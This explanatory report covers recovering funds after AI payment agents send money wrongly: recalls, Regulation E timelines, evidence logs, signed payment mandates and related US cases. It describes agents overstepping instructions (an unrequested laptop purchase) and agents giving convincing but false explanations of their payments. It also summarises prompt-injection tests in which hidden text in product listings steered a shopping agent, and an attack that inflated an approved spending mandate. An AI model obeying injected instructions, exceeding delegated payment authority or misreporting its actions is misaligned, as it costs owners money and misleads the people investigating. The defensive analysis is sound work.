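The recipient's bank can freeze only what is still in the account, so thieves move stolen money quickly, often through mules, people who receive it and pass it along. A mule may send it to another bank, withdraw cash or buy cryptocurrency. If the first bank can tell the FBI where the money went, the FBI can ask the next bank to freeze it too. But each new bank has to read the request, find the account and decide what to do, and the thief can transfer the money again in the meantime. In a takeover with 50 simultaneous ACH payments, the victim's bank may have to send 50 requests before it can start on the accounts the money moved to next.

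This is why acting within hours matters much more than meeting the formal deadlines. Ten banking days is two weeks, but a thief can empty an account in minutes. If a bank waits to learn everything that happened before it sends a recall, the money may already be gone.

The Missouri home buyer who fell for a forged email in March 2025 was luckier. The FBI's team got the recipient's account frozen and found that other victims had wired money into it. The account's owner was also the victim of a scam, in which someone pretends to overpay and asks for the difference back, and had been told to send $1 million to an account in Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank asked the sending bank to check the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

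Freezing that account was clearly right, even though its owner had also been deceived. A freeze keeps the money in place and does not establish that the account holder is a criminal. This distinction matters more with agents, because they are more likely than thieves to send money to someone who has done nothing wrong.

### When the recipient is an honest merchant

A hijacked agent often sends money to the outsider or a mule, as a thief would. The bank can then ask for a freeze, as it would after a takeover. Under Nacha's rules, a takeover payment is unauthorized, while a payment is made under "false pretenses" if someone obtained it by misrepresenting their identity, their authority or who owns the account. False pretenses would cover a payment obtained with a forged invoice. They would probably also cover one obtained with a hidden instruction that an agent mistakes for its owner's, since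 the outsider is claiming authority he does not have.

An agent that exceeds its instructions may pay an ordinary business. Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent to compare laptops, and it buys one for $1,200. The merchant received a valid order and shipped the laptop. Nobody impersonated anyone, and a bank has no good reason to freeze the merchant's account. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, calls such purchases "misauthorized" because the customer delegated a task to a genuine agent, but not this purchase. The article points out that the customer, the merchant, the payment company and the agent's platform may each have a plausible explanation but only part of the record.

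Ana should first try to cancel the order, which is often free if the laptop has not shipped. If it has, she can return it under the merchant's policy, though she may lose the shipping cost. A card dispute makes sense if the merchant refuses a return it had promised, or if Ana has good evidence that the agent exceeded its authority, but it should not be her first step. If she wins the dispute and keeps the laptop, the merchant loses both the laptop and the $1,200, and she no longer counts as an innocent owner.

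If the agent paid someone who supplied nothing, Ana may have a claim in restitution, the law on giving back money received by mistake. Courts generally make the recipient repay, though they may reduce the amount if he spent the money in good faith before learning of the mistake. A merchant who delivered what the agent ordered has a much better defence, because he gave something of value in return. Similarly, a company can try to cancel a wire on the ground that it did not owe the supplier the money, but that ground may not apply if the supplier correctly filled an order the agent should never have placed.

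An honest recipient can still be easier to deal with than a thief, because he answers the phone, usually has the money, and may care about his reputation. He may also be willing to refuse the payment. Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026) includes a provision that requires a bank to return an ACH credit by the opening of business on the second banking day after its customer tells it that he declines the payment. The bank does not have to return the payment if the account lacks enough money, the law bars the return, or the bank itself has a claim on the money. For this kind of mistake, a polite request to the recipient may work better than a fraud report.

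### The company's $180,000

The FBI's team often handles cases like the company's wire. The company asks its bank for a recall and files a complaint, and the recipient's bank freezes the remaining $110,000. That is 61% of the wire, which happens to match the team's rate for US accounts. The company would be in the same position if a bookkeeper had believed the forged email and sent the wire, so the recall procedure doesn't need to change when an agent makes the payment.

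The company has a ground for cancelling the wire because it owed the thief nothing. But the recipient's bank has a strong reason not to cancel the whole order. Doing so would undo its acceptance of all $180,000, and the bank would then have to pursue the thief for the $70,000 that has gone. The bank is more likely to offer the remaining $110,000 in exchange for an indemnity.

Even that money may not all belong to the company. If another victim had sent $90,000 to the same account, both would have claims to what was left. Splitting it in proportion to their losses would give the company about $73,000, although a court might divide it differently. To recover the missing $70,000, the company needs the recipient's bank to say where it went and the next bank to act in time. The company, its bank and perhaps the agent supplier would have to settle separately who bears any loss that remains.

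### Ana's $2,400

If a thief or a hijacked assistant sent Ana's $2,400, her bank can report fraud and ask the recipient's bank to return whatever is left. Little may be left, because the recipient had a day to move the money and could have done so within seconds. The FBI asks victims to file a complaint whatever the amount, and Ana's might help connect the recipient's account to other thefts. Her claim for a refund from her own bank does not depend on whether the recipient gives the money back.

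If the assistant made a mistake, Ana's chances of recovering the money depend on who the stranger is. If the assistant meant to pay a roofer but picked another person with the same name, that person has no right to the money, and his bank can send it back if he agrees. If he refuses or doesn't reply, Ana may have to sue him, probably in small claims court. If the stranger instead sold the assistant something and delivered it, she can only ask to return it.

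Her bank has to send its request before it knows which of these happened. On the RTP network, it cannot ask again after a refusal, so it should get the wording right. It could say that the customer disputes the payment, that an AI agent had access to her account, and that the cause is still unknown. It could also ask the other bank to hold only the $2,400. That would stop a thief from moving the money, while an innocent roofer could still use the rest of his account.

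The $600 is more likely to be recovered because it left after Ana reported the problem. If her bank is watching the account, it can ask for that money back within minutes. It may also have stronger grounds for asking. In a letter to US bank regulators, The Clearing House (2025) counts a payment as unauthorized if someone starts it after their authority has ended. Ana's bank could therefore call the $600 payment unauthorized even if her own assistant sent it, provided her report made clear that the assistant no longer had her permission.

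## Establishing whether a thief, the agent or the owner made the payment

Ana's bank can stop payments and send a recall without knowing who sent the $2,400, but it must find out before deciding her refund claim. The evidence banks normally use distinguishes customers from thieves, but Ana's assistant is neither and logs in with her password.

### What a bank checks after a takeover

A bank usually starts with its own records and asks the customer what happened.

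| Evidence | What suggests a takeover | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A phone or computer the customer has never used | She may have a new phone, or a thief may be controlling her own computer remotely |
| Location | A login from a city she is not in | Private networks and mobile carriers can give the wrong place, and a thief can rent a connection near her home |
| Login history | Failed attempts followed by a password reset | Customers forget passwords, while a thief who tricked her into revealing hers gets in on the first try |
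| Contact details | A new phone number or email address just before the payment | People change their numbers, and a thief in a hurry may not bother |
| Payees | A large payment to someone she has never paid | The deposit for a new roof looks the same |
| Her own account of events | A call from fake bank staff, or proof that she was elsewhere | Honest people forget details or leave out embarrassing ones, and a dishonest person can prepare a story |

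A new device, a changed phone number or a first payment to a stranger can each have an innocent explanation, so investigators look for combinations. All three within ten minutes are strong evidence of theft.

Regulation E sometimes lets a bank investigate by reviewing only its own records. The official commentary still requires the bank to look beyond the payment instruction if other information it holds could help, such as the account's history or where the customer usually makes payments. The bank may also need to check with its own service providers. But the supplier of Ana's assistant works for Ana rather than the bank, so her bank could finish such a review without asking for the assistant's records.

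### Why these signs fail with an agent

Suppose Ana's assistant has logged in to her bank account every morning for three months from its supplier's servers. The bank's software now treats those servers as one of her usual devices. If an outsider hijacks the assistant, or the assistant misreads a task, the only unusual sign is a new payee, because the payment comes from the same servers with the right password and no failed login attempts.

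A thief who stole the owner's password is easier to spot, because he will probably log in from somewhere else. But if he broke into the systems of the agent's supplier and works from there, his login may look like the agent's.

A new assistant causes the opposite problem, because the bank may suspect a takeover when the assistant is only checking a balance. Its first login comes from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre, perhaps at 3 a.m., and it may move through the bank's pages faster than a person could. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports a similar warning from the technology chief of a company that sells dispute software, who said that fraud systems had learned to recognise human habits from signs such as purchase patterns and session data, and that agents are too consistent and methodical to fit them. The explanation is plausible, though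 the company profits from concern about disputes.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq add that a criminal's agent could pose as a legitimate one. They expect it to be hard, early in a dispute, to tell such an agent from a genuine one that misread its instructions or that a criminal has taken over.

The bank can ask Ana which assistant she uses and ask the supplier which servers it runs on, then separate logins that came from those servers from logins that didn't. This will usually identify a thief with a stolen password, but it won't distinguish a hijacked assistant from a mistaken one.

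### Records that could settle the question

Most of the evidence about an agent is held outside the bank. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) says a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's instructions | The owner and usually the supplier | Whether she asked for this payment | Instructions can be vague, and she may have given some by voice or deleted them |
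| The agent's action log | The supplier, or the owner if the agent runs on her computer | Whether the agent made the payment, and when | The log may be incomplete, and whoever holds it may have an interest in the result |
| What the agent read before paying | The supplier, her email provider or a website's owner | Whether an outsider's message steered it | Web pages change, and the supplier may not have kept a copy |
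| The supplier's security records | The supplier | Whether someone stole her credentials | The supplier may have missed the theft or may not want to admit it |
| Session data | The bank | Which login made the payment, and from where | The bank cannot tell software from a person using the same login |
| The recipient's account | The recipient's bank | Whether the money went to a mule or an ordinary business | Privacy rules may limit what the bank can share, and a mule may also be a victim |

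The most useful test is to compare the bank's session data with the agent's log. If the bank has a payment at 2:03 p.m. and a complete log has no activity at that time, someone other than the agent made it. If both have the payment, the agent made it, and the investigator needs to know what it read just beforehand. An email containing the stranger's account number suggests that an outsider caused the payment. If nothing the agent read mentioned the stranger, but Ana had asked it to pay someone with a similar name, a mistake is much more likely.

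Asking the agent to explain a payment is a poor way to establish who made it. A language model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't match what happened, and an agent hijacked by an outsider may still be following that person's instructions when it answers.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) reduces an investigation to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, builds on that framework and sets three conditions for evidence that an agent followed the rules:

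- **An independent record.** Someone other than the agent must keep a record of the same actions. In Ana's case, the bank's list of payments serves this purpose.
- **Approval of the exact action.** The owner must have approved this amount and this payee. If Ana typed "yes" in a chat window, the log also has to establish what she was agreeing to.
- **A complete log.** A digital signature can reveal whether anyone changed an entry, but it cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote.

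Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm's rules require a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. The agent sends one to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the firm's authorization server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, the agent broke the rule. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the auditor should give a verdict of "undecidable" and name the missing record. Ana's bank should do the same if the supplier has no log for the afternoon of the payment, because the gap doesn't prove that the assistant was idle.

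Disputes between companies have the same problem. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a retailer's purchasing agent pays a supplier $500,000. Two days later, the supplier calls the transaction unauthorized, while the retailer says the agent acted within its mandate. Each company has its own logs, which may be incomplete or altered. The paper proposes a shared timeline of events, with a fingerprint of the data on a public blockchain so that anyone can check for later changes. This would reveal whether someone had rewritten a log, but not whether the original entry was false.

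These records may be harder to get than to interpret. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September 2026 that dispute processes leave out some of the relevant parties. As soon as Ana has paused the assistant, she should ask the supplier to preserve everything from the days around the payment, since the supplier may delete logs on a schedule. She should share only what concerns the payment, because the full log could include private messages. A company can prepare better by writing access to logs into its contract with the supplier, as the lawyers on Mondaq suggest.

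The company that wired $180,000 is in a better position than Ana because the forged email, with the false account number in it, is probably still in its mailbox. The time the email arrived can be compared with the time of the wire.

### How signed purchase instructions work

Payment companies are trying to create better evidence before a dispute begins, using schemes that rely on digital signatures. The signer signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

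Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls its signed permissions mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. When the owner is present, a purchase works like this under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed cart, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the cart.
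3. A "trusted surface", a consent screen that no language model controls, displays the purchase to the owner. She approves it, and the system signs the mandates.
4. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment mandate before releasing them. The merchant checks that the cart matches the one it signed.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The owner can also sign limits in advance, such as one pair of running shoes for up to $120, and let the agent buy while she is away. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. When the agent finds a pair for $110, it signs the purchase with its own key, and the companies involved check the purchase against her limits.

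In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates, cart and receipts belong together. The agent or the merchant can supply the checkout mandate. The agent, the card network, the payment processor or the company that released the card details can supply the payment mandate. A bank that released the card details could therefore prove the approved amount but might have to ask someone else what the owner had agreed to buy. The specification has no rules on how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator gets them.

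How well a signed mandate proves the owner's approval also depends on who holds the signing key. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signature may come from the user's own credential or from a key held by a trusted agent provider. If the provider holds the key, its signature proves the owner's approval only if the provider obtained that approval properly, so it is weak evidence when the owner blames the provider.

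Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its request to a merchant, and the merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry of agents, as VentureBeat describes. A valid signature establishes that the request is authentic and unaltered, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. That helps against an impostor, but a hijacked agent can still sign with its real key. Under separate Visa rules, companies that provide agent payments must register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. An investigator would need those records to learn what the owner had asked for.

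Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in one record. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer presents it as a clear trail for disputes (Fourez, 2026). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, describes a biometric step in which the owner confirms that she intends to pay. A fingerprint or face scan is better evidence of her presence than a password, which her agent may know.

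The schemes are still developing. Google and Mastercard have handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance (DesignRush, *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*). An executive at the payments company Juspay said the industry was still working out what information must accompany a payment, and thought standards could emerge in 12 to 18 months (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*).

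None of this would have helped Ana, whose assistant logged in with her password and sent an instant payment. Her bank didn't require a signed mandate, so the lack of one doesn't suggest theft. If it had required one for the assistant's payments, a thief with her password would have had a harder time pretending to be the assistant.

### Tests of signed instructions and fraud detection

AP2's designers promise "non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning proof that the owner cannot later deny. Two published tests give reasons to doubt that a signature provides such proof.

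In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's design with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes in 30 trials on synthetic data. In ten ordinary trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten trials with hidden instructions in a product description, it ranked the attacker's product first every time, and six of those choices clearly contradicted the user's request. In the last ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other people's data and succeeded twice.

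The ranking result is strong for a test of only one request and one model. The researchers measured which product ranked first, but not how many owners would have approved it. The owner still had to review the cart in that version of the system, and many people would notice the wrong shoes but would be less likely to notice that a better offer was missing.

Aviv and colleagues examined the newer version of AP2, which Google released in April 2026. They listed 48 threats, rated eight high, and demonstrated all eight on their own test system. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. Misleading information from the merchant and a weakened check inside the agent led to a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no limit on whom the agent could pay. The consent screen described the extra amount as headroom, the user approved it, and the merchant charged $80 for the same camera.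 All the signatures were valid, so an investigator who checked only the signatures would conclude that the user had agreed to pay $80.

They recommend that the consent screen display the exact maximum and reject anything above the user's original limit. They also point to missing evidence, such as consent prompts that look official but leave no record, and deletion rules that destroy evidence needed later. They had no complete public AP2 system to test, and their risk scores assume no other defences. The demonstrations show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in shops.

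Fraud detection has a related weakness. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026), who works at American Express, tested a system that considers spending habits along with an agent's identity, limits and permissions. He added 1,422 simulated agents and 12,317 simulated attacks to about 1.3 million synthetic card transactions.

| Simulated attack | Share detected |
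|---|---|
| Agent acts outside its permitted scope | 100% |
| Someone misuses delegated spending authority | 100% |
| Agent departs sharply from its usual behaviour | 99.77% |
| Attacker impersonates a trusted agent | 99.73% |
| Attacker takes over or manipulates a legitimate agent | 72.27% |

The perfect scores are less impressive because the simulation gave every agent explicit permissions, and the system could check each payment against them. An assistant with Ana's banking password has no such limits on file. The compromised-agent scenario is closest to her case, and in it the system approved 27.29% of the payments outright.

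It also sent 1.03% of legitimate payments for review or rejected them. Fraud made up only about 0.6% of the original data, so at that rate the legitimate payments stopped would outnumber all the fraudulent ones. A bank can reasonably hold a payment that its software flags, but the flag is weak evidence of whether the customer is telling the truth. Ogunsusi cautions that the results come from a simulation and don't establish how the system would perform on real agent payments.

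### False claims and wrongful refusals

Some owners will blame an agent for payments they wanted, perhaps because they regret a purchase. Aviv and colleagues list this as a threat: a user gives real consent and later denies it. Blaming the AI is a convenient excuse because assistants do make mistakes and the owner may control some of the evidence.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often customers dispute payments they made themselves, which the card industry calls friendly fraud. Many estimates come from companies that sell merchants help with disputes, and a bank often can't distinguish a lie from a forgotten purchase. Customers' claims that an agent made the payment are too new to have a track record.

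A bank that focuses only on catching liars will also refuse claims from honest customers. Suppose 100 customers report payments that they say their assistants made against their wishes, and ten are lying. All 100 payments came through the assistant's usual login with the correct password, so the bank can't use the login to tell who is lying. If it treats the login as proof that the customer wanted the payment, it catches the ten liars but wrongly accuses 90 honest people.

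US law doesn't let a bank refuse a consumer's claim on suspicion alone. If the dispute reaches court, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes the bank prove that the transfer was authorized. A bank that rejects a claim must also explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. (The bank may argue that Ana authorized the transfer by giving the assistant her password, but that is a question about the law and not about whether she is honest.)

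The bank can better detect a false claim by checking facts that would differ between an honest owner and a liar, such as whether Ana had paid this person before, asked for this payment in her own words, or kept what the money bought. It should get her version of events before telling her what its records contain, so that she cannot fit a story to them. It should then ask her about any contradiction, because there may be a good explanation. For example, the assistant might also have made an earlier payment to the same stranger.

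### Deciding Ana's claim

Ana's bank should start with the login, because it already has the session data and can check for a thief without anyone's help. If the payment came from the supplier's servers, the bank should ask Ana to get the assistant's log and whatever the assistant read before the payment. The bank can also check whether the $600 payment came from the same session. If it did, the same party probably made both payments.

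Sometimes the evidence will not exist, because the supplier kept no log or has gone out of business. The bank then shouldn't record the most likely explanation as a finding. It may still establish part of the answer, for example that the payment came from the supplier's servers and not from Ana's phone. Regulation E's deadlines limit how long the bank can wait for a supplier that doesn't reply.

| Finding | Bank's session data | Agent and supplier records | Recipient | What the bank should do |
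|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1: a thief used Ana's password | Usually a login from a machine that neither Ana nor the assistant uses | No such payment in a complete log, and perhaps signs of a break-in | Often the thief or a mule | Handle it as an ordinary takeover and ask the supplier to warn its other customers |
| Variant 2: an outsider hijacked the assistant | The assistant's usual login | The payment is in the log, soon after the assistant read an outsider's instructions | Often the outsider or a mule | Preserve the message, report the fraud and apply the rules on payments by an owner's agent |
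| Variant 3: the assistant made a mistake | The assistant's usual login | The payment is in the log, with a task it misread and no outside instructions | Often someone uninvolved in fraud | Ask the recipient to return the money and apply the rules on payments by an owner's agent |
| Ana wanted the payment | The assistant's usual login or her own phone | Her own request for this payee and amount | Often someone she knows | Show her the evidence and hear her reply before refusing |
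| The evidence is missing or fits several causes | Unclear, or only the assistant's usual login | No log, or one with gaps | Unknown | Record the cause as undecided, name the missing record and who should have it, keep the agent locked out, and refuse the claim only if the bank can prove that the payment was authorized |

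## The Regulation E claim: deadlines, provisional credit and loss limits

Ana can claim a refund without waiting for the recall or the supplier's logs. Regulation E sets a timetable for her bank that starts when she reports the payment, and limits her losses. In variant 1, where a thief used her stolen password, the timetable and the limit apply as usual.

### From notice to decision

Ana can give notice in person, by phone or in writing. Notice counts once she takes reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no employee reads or hears it, and a letter counts from the day she mails it. The bank is also treated as having notice if it learns of facts that would reasonably lead it to believe a theft has happened or may happen. A warning from the agent supplier about stolen passwords could plausibly meet that test. Such notice would limit Ana's losses, but the investigation timetable starts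 only when she reports the error.

For that, the bank needs her name and account number, her reasons for thinking there is an error and, as far as she can, the type, date and amount of the payment. It must receive the report within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the payment. Benton (2025), a specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out the next steps in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, a guide for banks.

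The bank must start investigating promptly, without first making Ana file a police report or take the matter up with the merchant, and without waiting for her to send more information. It may ask for her assistant's log, but it must keep investigating while the supplier looks for it.

The bank then has 10 business days to finish. If it needs longer, it can usually take up to 45 calendar days from her notice, but only if it gives her provisional credit, which means putting the disputed money back in her account while it investigates. Some payments have longer limits:

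| Payment | Limit without provisional credit | Limit with provisional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Most electronic transfers | 10 business days | 45 calendar days |
| Debit card purchases at a point of sale, and transfers started outside the US | 10 business days | 90 calendar days |
| Transfers within 30 days of the first deposit into a new account | 20 business days | 90 calendar days |

If the $2,400 leaves Ana's account on Monday, March 1, and she phones the bank on Tuesday, the bank must either decide her claim by March 16 or credit her account by then and decide by April 16. The credit must cover the full disputed amount plus any interest, but the bank may hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis for believing that the transfer was unauthorized and has met the conditions for charging her for any of the loss. Once she adds the $600 to her claim, she would get at least $2,950. The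 bank must tell her about the credit within two business days, and she can spend the money freely during the investigation.

If a customer reports the error by phone, the bank may require written confirmation within 10 business days of the call. If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the bank can take the full 45 days to investigate without provisionally crediting the account. Ana should send hers the same day she calls, from an email account the assistant can't use.

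If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. It has three business days after finishing the investigation to report the result. If it rejects the claim, it can take back the provisional credit, but it must tell Ana the date and amount. For five business days after that notice, it must also honor her checks and preauthorized transfers without overdraft fees, provided the credit would have covered them. Her rent could still go out that week, but she would soon have to replace the money. If she repeats the same claim after a proper investigation, the bank generally does not have to investigate again.

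### What Ana can lose

Section 1005.6 of the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, sets the loss limits. They depend on whether the thief used an access device, meaning a card, code or other means by which a consumer can start a transfer. Ana's banking password is such a code.

If she reports within two business days of learning that someone has stolen it, she can lose at most $50, or the amount taken before her report if that is less. If she reports later than that, the limit is the lesser of $500 and the sum of two amounts:

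- $50, or whatever the thief took within the two business days if that was less; and
- whatever he took after those two days and before her report, if the bank establishes that a report within the two days would have prevented it.

A separate 60-day reporting deadline runs from the date the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer. If Ana misses it, she can be liable for everything the thief takes from the end of the 60 days until she reports the transfer. This liability has no cap, but the bank must again establish that a timely report would have prevented the loss. She may also owe up to $500 for the earlier transfers.

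The two-day period excludes the day Ana learns of the theft and any day that is not a business day. It ends at midnight on the second business day, regardless of the bank's opening hours. A breach notice from the agent supplier could start the period before any money is taken. If the assistant sorts her email and files the notice without her seeing it, Ana can reasonably say she had not learned of the theft, although the bank might argue that the assistant's knowledge counts as hers.

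Suppose Ana learns of the theft on March 1, the day the $2,400 leaves, and the bank sends her statement on March 31. The 60 days then end on May 30. Her loss depends on when she reports and also on when the second payment leaves:

| Ana reports on | The $600 leaves | Most she can lose | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, one day later | An hour after her report | $50 | $50 of the $2,400, and nothing for a payment after her report |
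| March 8, five business days later | An hour after her report | $50 | The same, because no money left between March 3 and her report |
| March 8, five business days later | March 5 | $500 | $50 plus $600 is $650, which is over the $500 limit |
| June 10, after the 60-day point | June 8 | $650 | $50 of the $2,400, plus all of the $600 |

A late report costs Ana nothing extra unless the thief takes more money in the meantime. If he had taken the remaining $6,600 on June 8, after the 60-day point, she could have lost $6,650. By June 10 it would also be too late to require the bank to investigate the $2,400 payment, so she could not count on provisional credit for it. She could still dispute the June 8 payment, because the 60 days for requesting an investigation run separately for each payment, from the first statement that shows it.

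The $500 and $650 figures apply only if the bank can prove that a timely report would have stopped the second payment. A bank that let $600 leave an hour after Ana called might struggle to prove that.

Courts don't reject a whole claim just because the customer reported late. JPMorgan Chase refused to repay a customer $300,000 in withdrawals, and a lower court dismissed her suit because she had waited so long to report them. A federal appeals court revived the suit in 2021 (Justia, *Widjaja v. JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*, 2021). The bank must also extend the deadlines if something like a hospital stay or a long trip caused the delay.

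If the thief used no access device, for example by pulling money with only the account and routing numbers, Ana owes nothing for transfers up to the 60-day point. She would lose nothing in the first three cases and up to $600 in the last.

### Carelessness and the burden of proof

A bank can't charge Ana more because she was careless. The regulation lists the circumstances in which a consumer bears part of a loss, and negligence isn't one of them. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) points out that even someone who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same limits. The bank can lower the limits by contract but can't raise them, and card networks often promise that cardholders will pay nothing. A bank that never gave Ana the required disclosures about her liability and how to report a theft can't charge her even the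 $50.

The only incentive the rule leaves customers is to report quickly. That makes sense, because a quick report lets the bank stop the next payment, while arguing about how well a customer guarded her password saves no money. Cato Institute's *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams* objects that customers who don't bear their losses have less reason to be cautious, and that charging the victim's bank doesn't deter the thief or the bank that holds his account. The first objection is stronger for agents than for stolen cards, since the owner chooses the software and how much access it gets. But the carelessness rule limits only losses from unauthorized transfers, and it doesn't settle whether a payment is unauthorized when the owner gave the software access to her account.

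The bank has the burden of proving that Ana authorized the transfer. If it can't, it has to treat the transfer as unauthorized and refund her, less whatever she owes under the loss limits.

### Business accounts and wires

Regulation E does not cover business accounts, even those of very small businesses. World Journal's *疑遭Zelle偷轉2000元 女業主要告銀行* describes Karleen Cox, who runs a physical therapy clinic in California. In 2026 the clinic lost nearly $2,000 from its Bank of America account when someone sent the money through Zelle, a payment service owned by large US banks. The bank had blocked several payments to the same recipient the day before, but it refused her claim three times in identical words because the device matched earlier activity. It later refused a fourth time, and she borrowed money to pay her staff. The company that wired $180,000 would have no right to provisional credit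 either.

Consumers' wires are harder to classify. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers that a bank makes for a consumer through an interbank service not designed mainly for consumers. For decades, banks and regulators took that to exclude the whole wire. Gygi (2025) gives the example of a customer who lost about $10,000 by wire to thieves posing as her bank. Her bank refused to refund her, though her loss would have been limited to $50 if the thieves had used another kind of electronic transfer.

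New York's attorney general is challenging that reading in a suit against Citibank. In January 2025, a federal district judge accepted her argument that a consumer's wire consists of a transfer from the customer to their bank, a transfer between banks, and a transfer from the second bank to the recipient. He held that the Act excludes only the transfer between banks, so a fraudulent debit from the customer's account could still be covered. The CFPB made a similar argument to the court in *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*, supporting coverage for wires that customers start online.

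According to Mondaq's *Does Regulation E Apply To Consumer Online Wire Transfers?*, Citibank argues on appeal that a "transfer of funds" means the whole process of moving money from sender to recipient, and that regulators have long read the Act that way. It also argues that Congress would not have needed to extend some of the Act's protections to cross-border transfers in 2010 if the Act already covered consumers' wires. Its best argument is probably that the judge's reading makes the exclusion redundant, because the transfer between banks doesn't involve a consumer's account and so wouldn't be covered even without the exclusion.

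In September 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed to hear the case. Perera (2026) reported in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the judges seemed responsive to Citibank at the hearing on April 6, 2026. They had not ruled by May 4, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

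Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* contrasts the Citibank ruling with *Jung v. Discover Bank*, in which a court held that the Act did not cover a consumer's wire. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes *Chen v. Bank of America*, in which a scammer took control of a customer's phone and moved $106,000 to another bank. The customer reported it within minutes, but the bank denied the claim because it considered the transfers wires. The court ruled that one wire among several steps did not remove the Act's protection, but it has not yet decided whether the transfers were unauthorized. The bank says they were authorized because they came from the customer's own phone and looked like his other payments. A bank could make a similar argument about transfers made through an AI assistant's usual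 login.

Ana's personal account sent instant payments, so the dispute over wires shouldn't affect her. Until the courts settle that dispute, an owner who lets an agent send wires risks losing these protections even if a thief sends the money.

### How banks have broken the rules

Some banks have refused claims without properly investigating them. In a 2019 enforcement case, the CFPB found that a bank had summarily denied disputes if the customer had dealt with the same merchant before, and had not considered the customer's statement that the payment was unauthorized or for the wrong amount. The bureau's examiners also found banks that would not start or finish an investigation until the customer sent more information. If an AI assistant shops at the same few stores every week, a bank could cite past dealings with the merchant as an excuse to deny nearly every dispute over its purchases.

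*Newman v. JPMorgan Chase*, a customer's suit under the Act, shows how long a refund can take. Starting in January 2022, someone made 25 unauthorized transfers totaling $46,975 from Sari Newman's savings account. She reported them that April, and the bank provisionally credited her only $38,975, according to the Second Circuit (2025). The bank then wrongly rejected her claim because of what it took to be her electronic signature. It repaid $32,975 only after she sued, as Casemine's *EFTA's Bona Fide Error Defense Reaches Factual Investigation Errors* recounts.

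Newman still lost in court. The Act protects a bank from liability for an unintentional mistake if it had reasonable procedures for avoiding such mistakes, and the judges applied that defense to a factual mistake in an investigation. Their order is not binding precedent, but if other courts follow it, a bank that honestly misreads an agent's records could refuse a valid claim, pay months later and owe no damages for the delay.

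Federal enforcement has also weakened. The CFPB stopped most enforcement soon after President Trump's second term began, and in March 2025 it dropped a case over fraud on Zelle. New York then brought a similar suit, and in July 2026 a state judge allowed it to proceed, according to The Daily Record's *Zelle must face New York attorney general’s lawsuit over fraud, judge rules* (2026).

Customers are suing too. In one case, five Bank of America customers say callers posing as bank staff tricked them into giving up account details, after which $850 to $3,500 left their accounts through Zelle. They allege that the bank refused provisional credit and refunds. ABA Banking Journal's *North Carolina federal court trims Zelle fraud class action against BofA* (2025) reports that a court dismissed their claims under state consumer laws in August 2025, but their claim under the Electronic Fund Transfer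 Act continues.

### What the deadlines would do for an agent's owner

If a payment by Ana's own assistant can qualify as unauthorized, the timetable would help her most when the evidence is slow to arrive. If the supplier still hasn't sent the log by March 16, the bank would have to decide without it or return at least $2,950 to Ana while it kept investigating. With that money, she could pay her rent before anyone knew whether a thief, a hijacked assistant or a misread task had caused the loss.

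If the log never arrived, the bank would still have to decide by April 16 on the evidence it had. If it couldn't prove that Ana had authorized the payments, the refund would become permanent. She would lose at most $50, and the bank could try to recover the rest from the recipient or the supplier.

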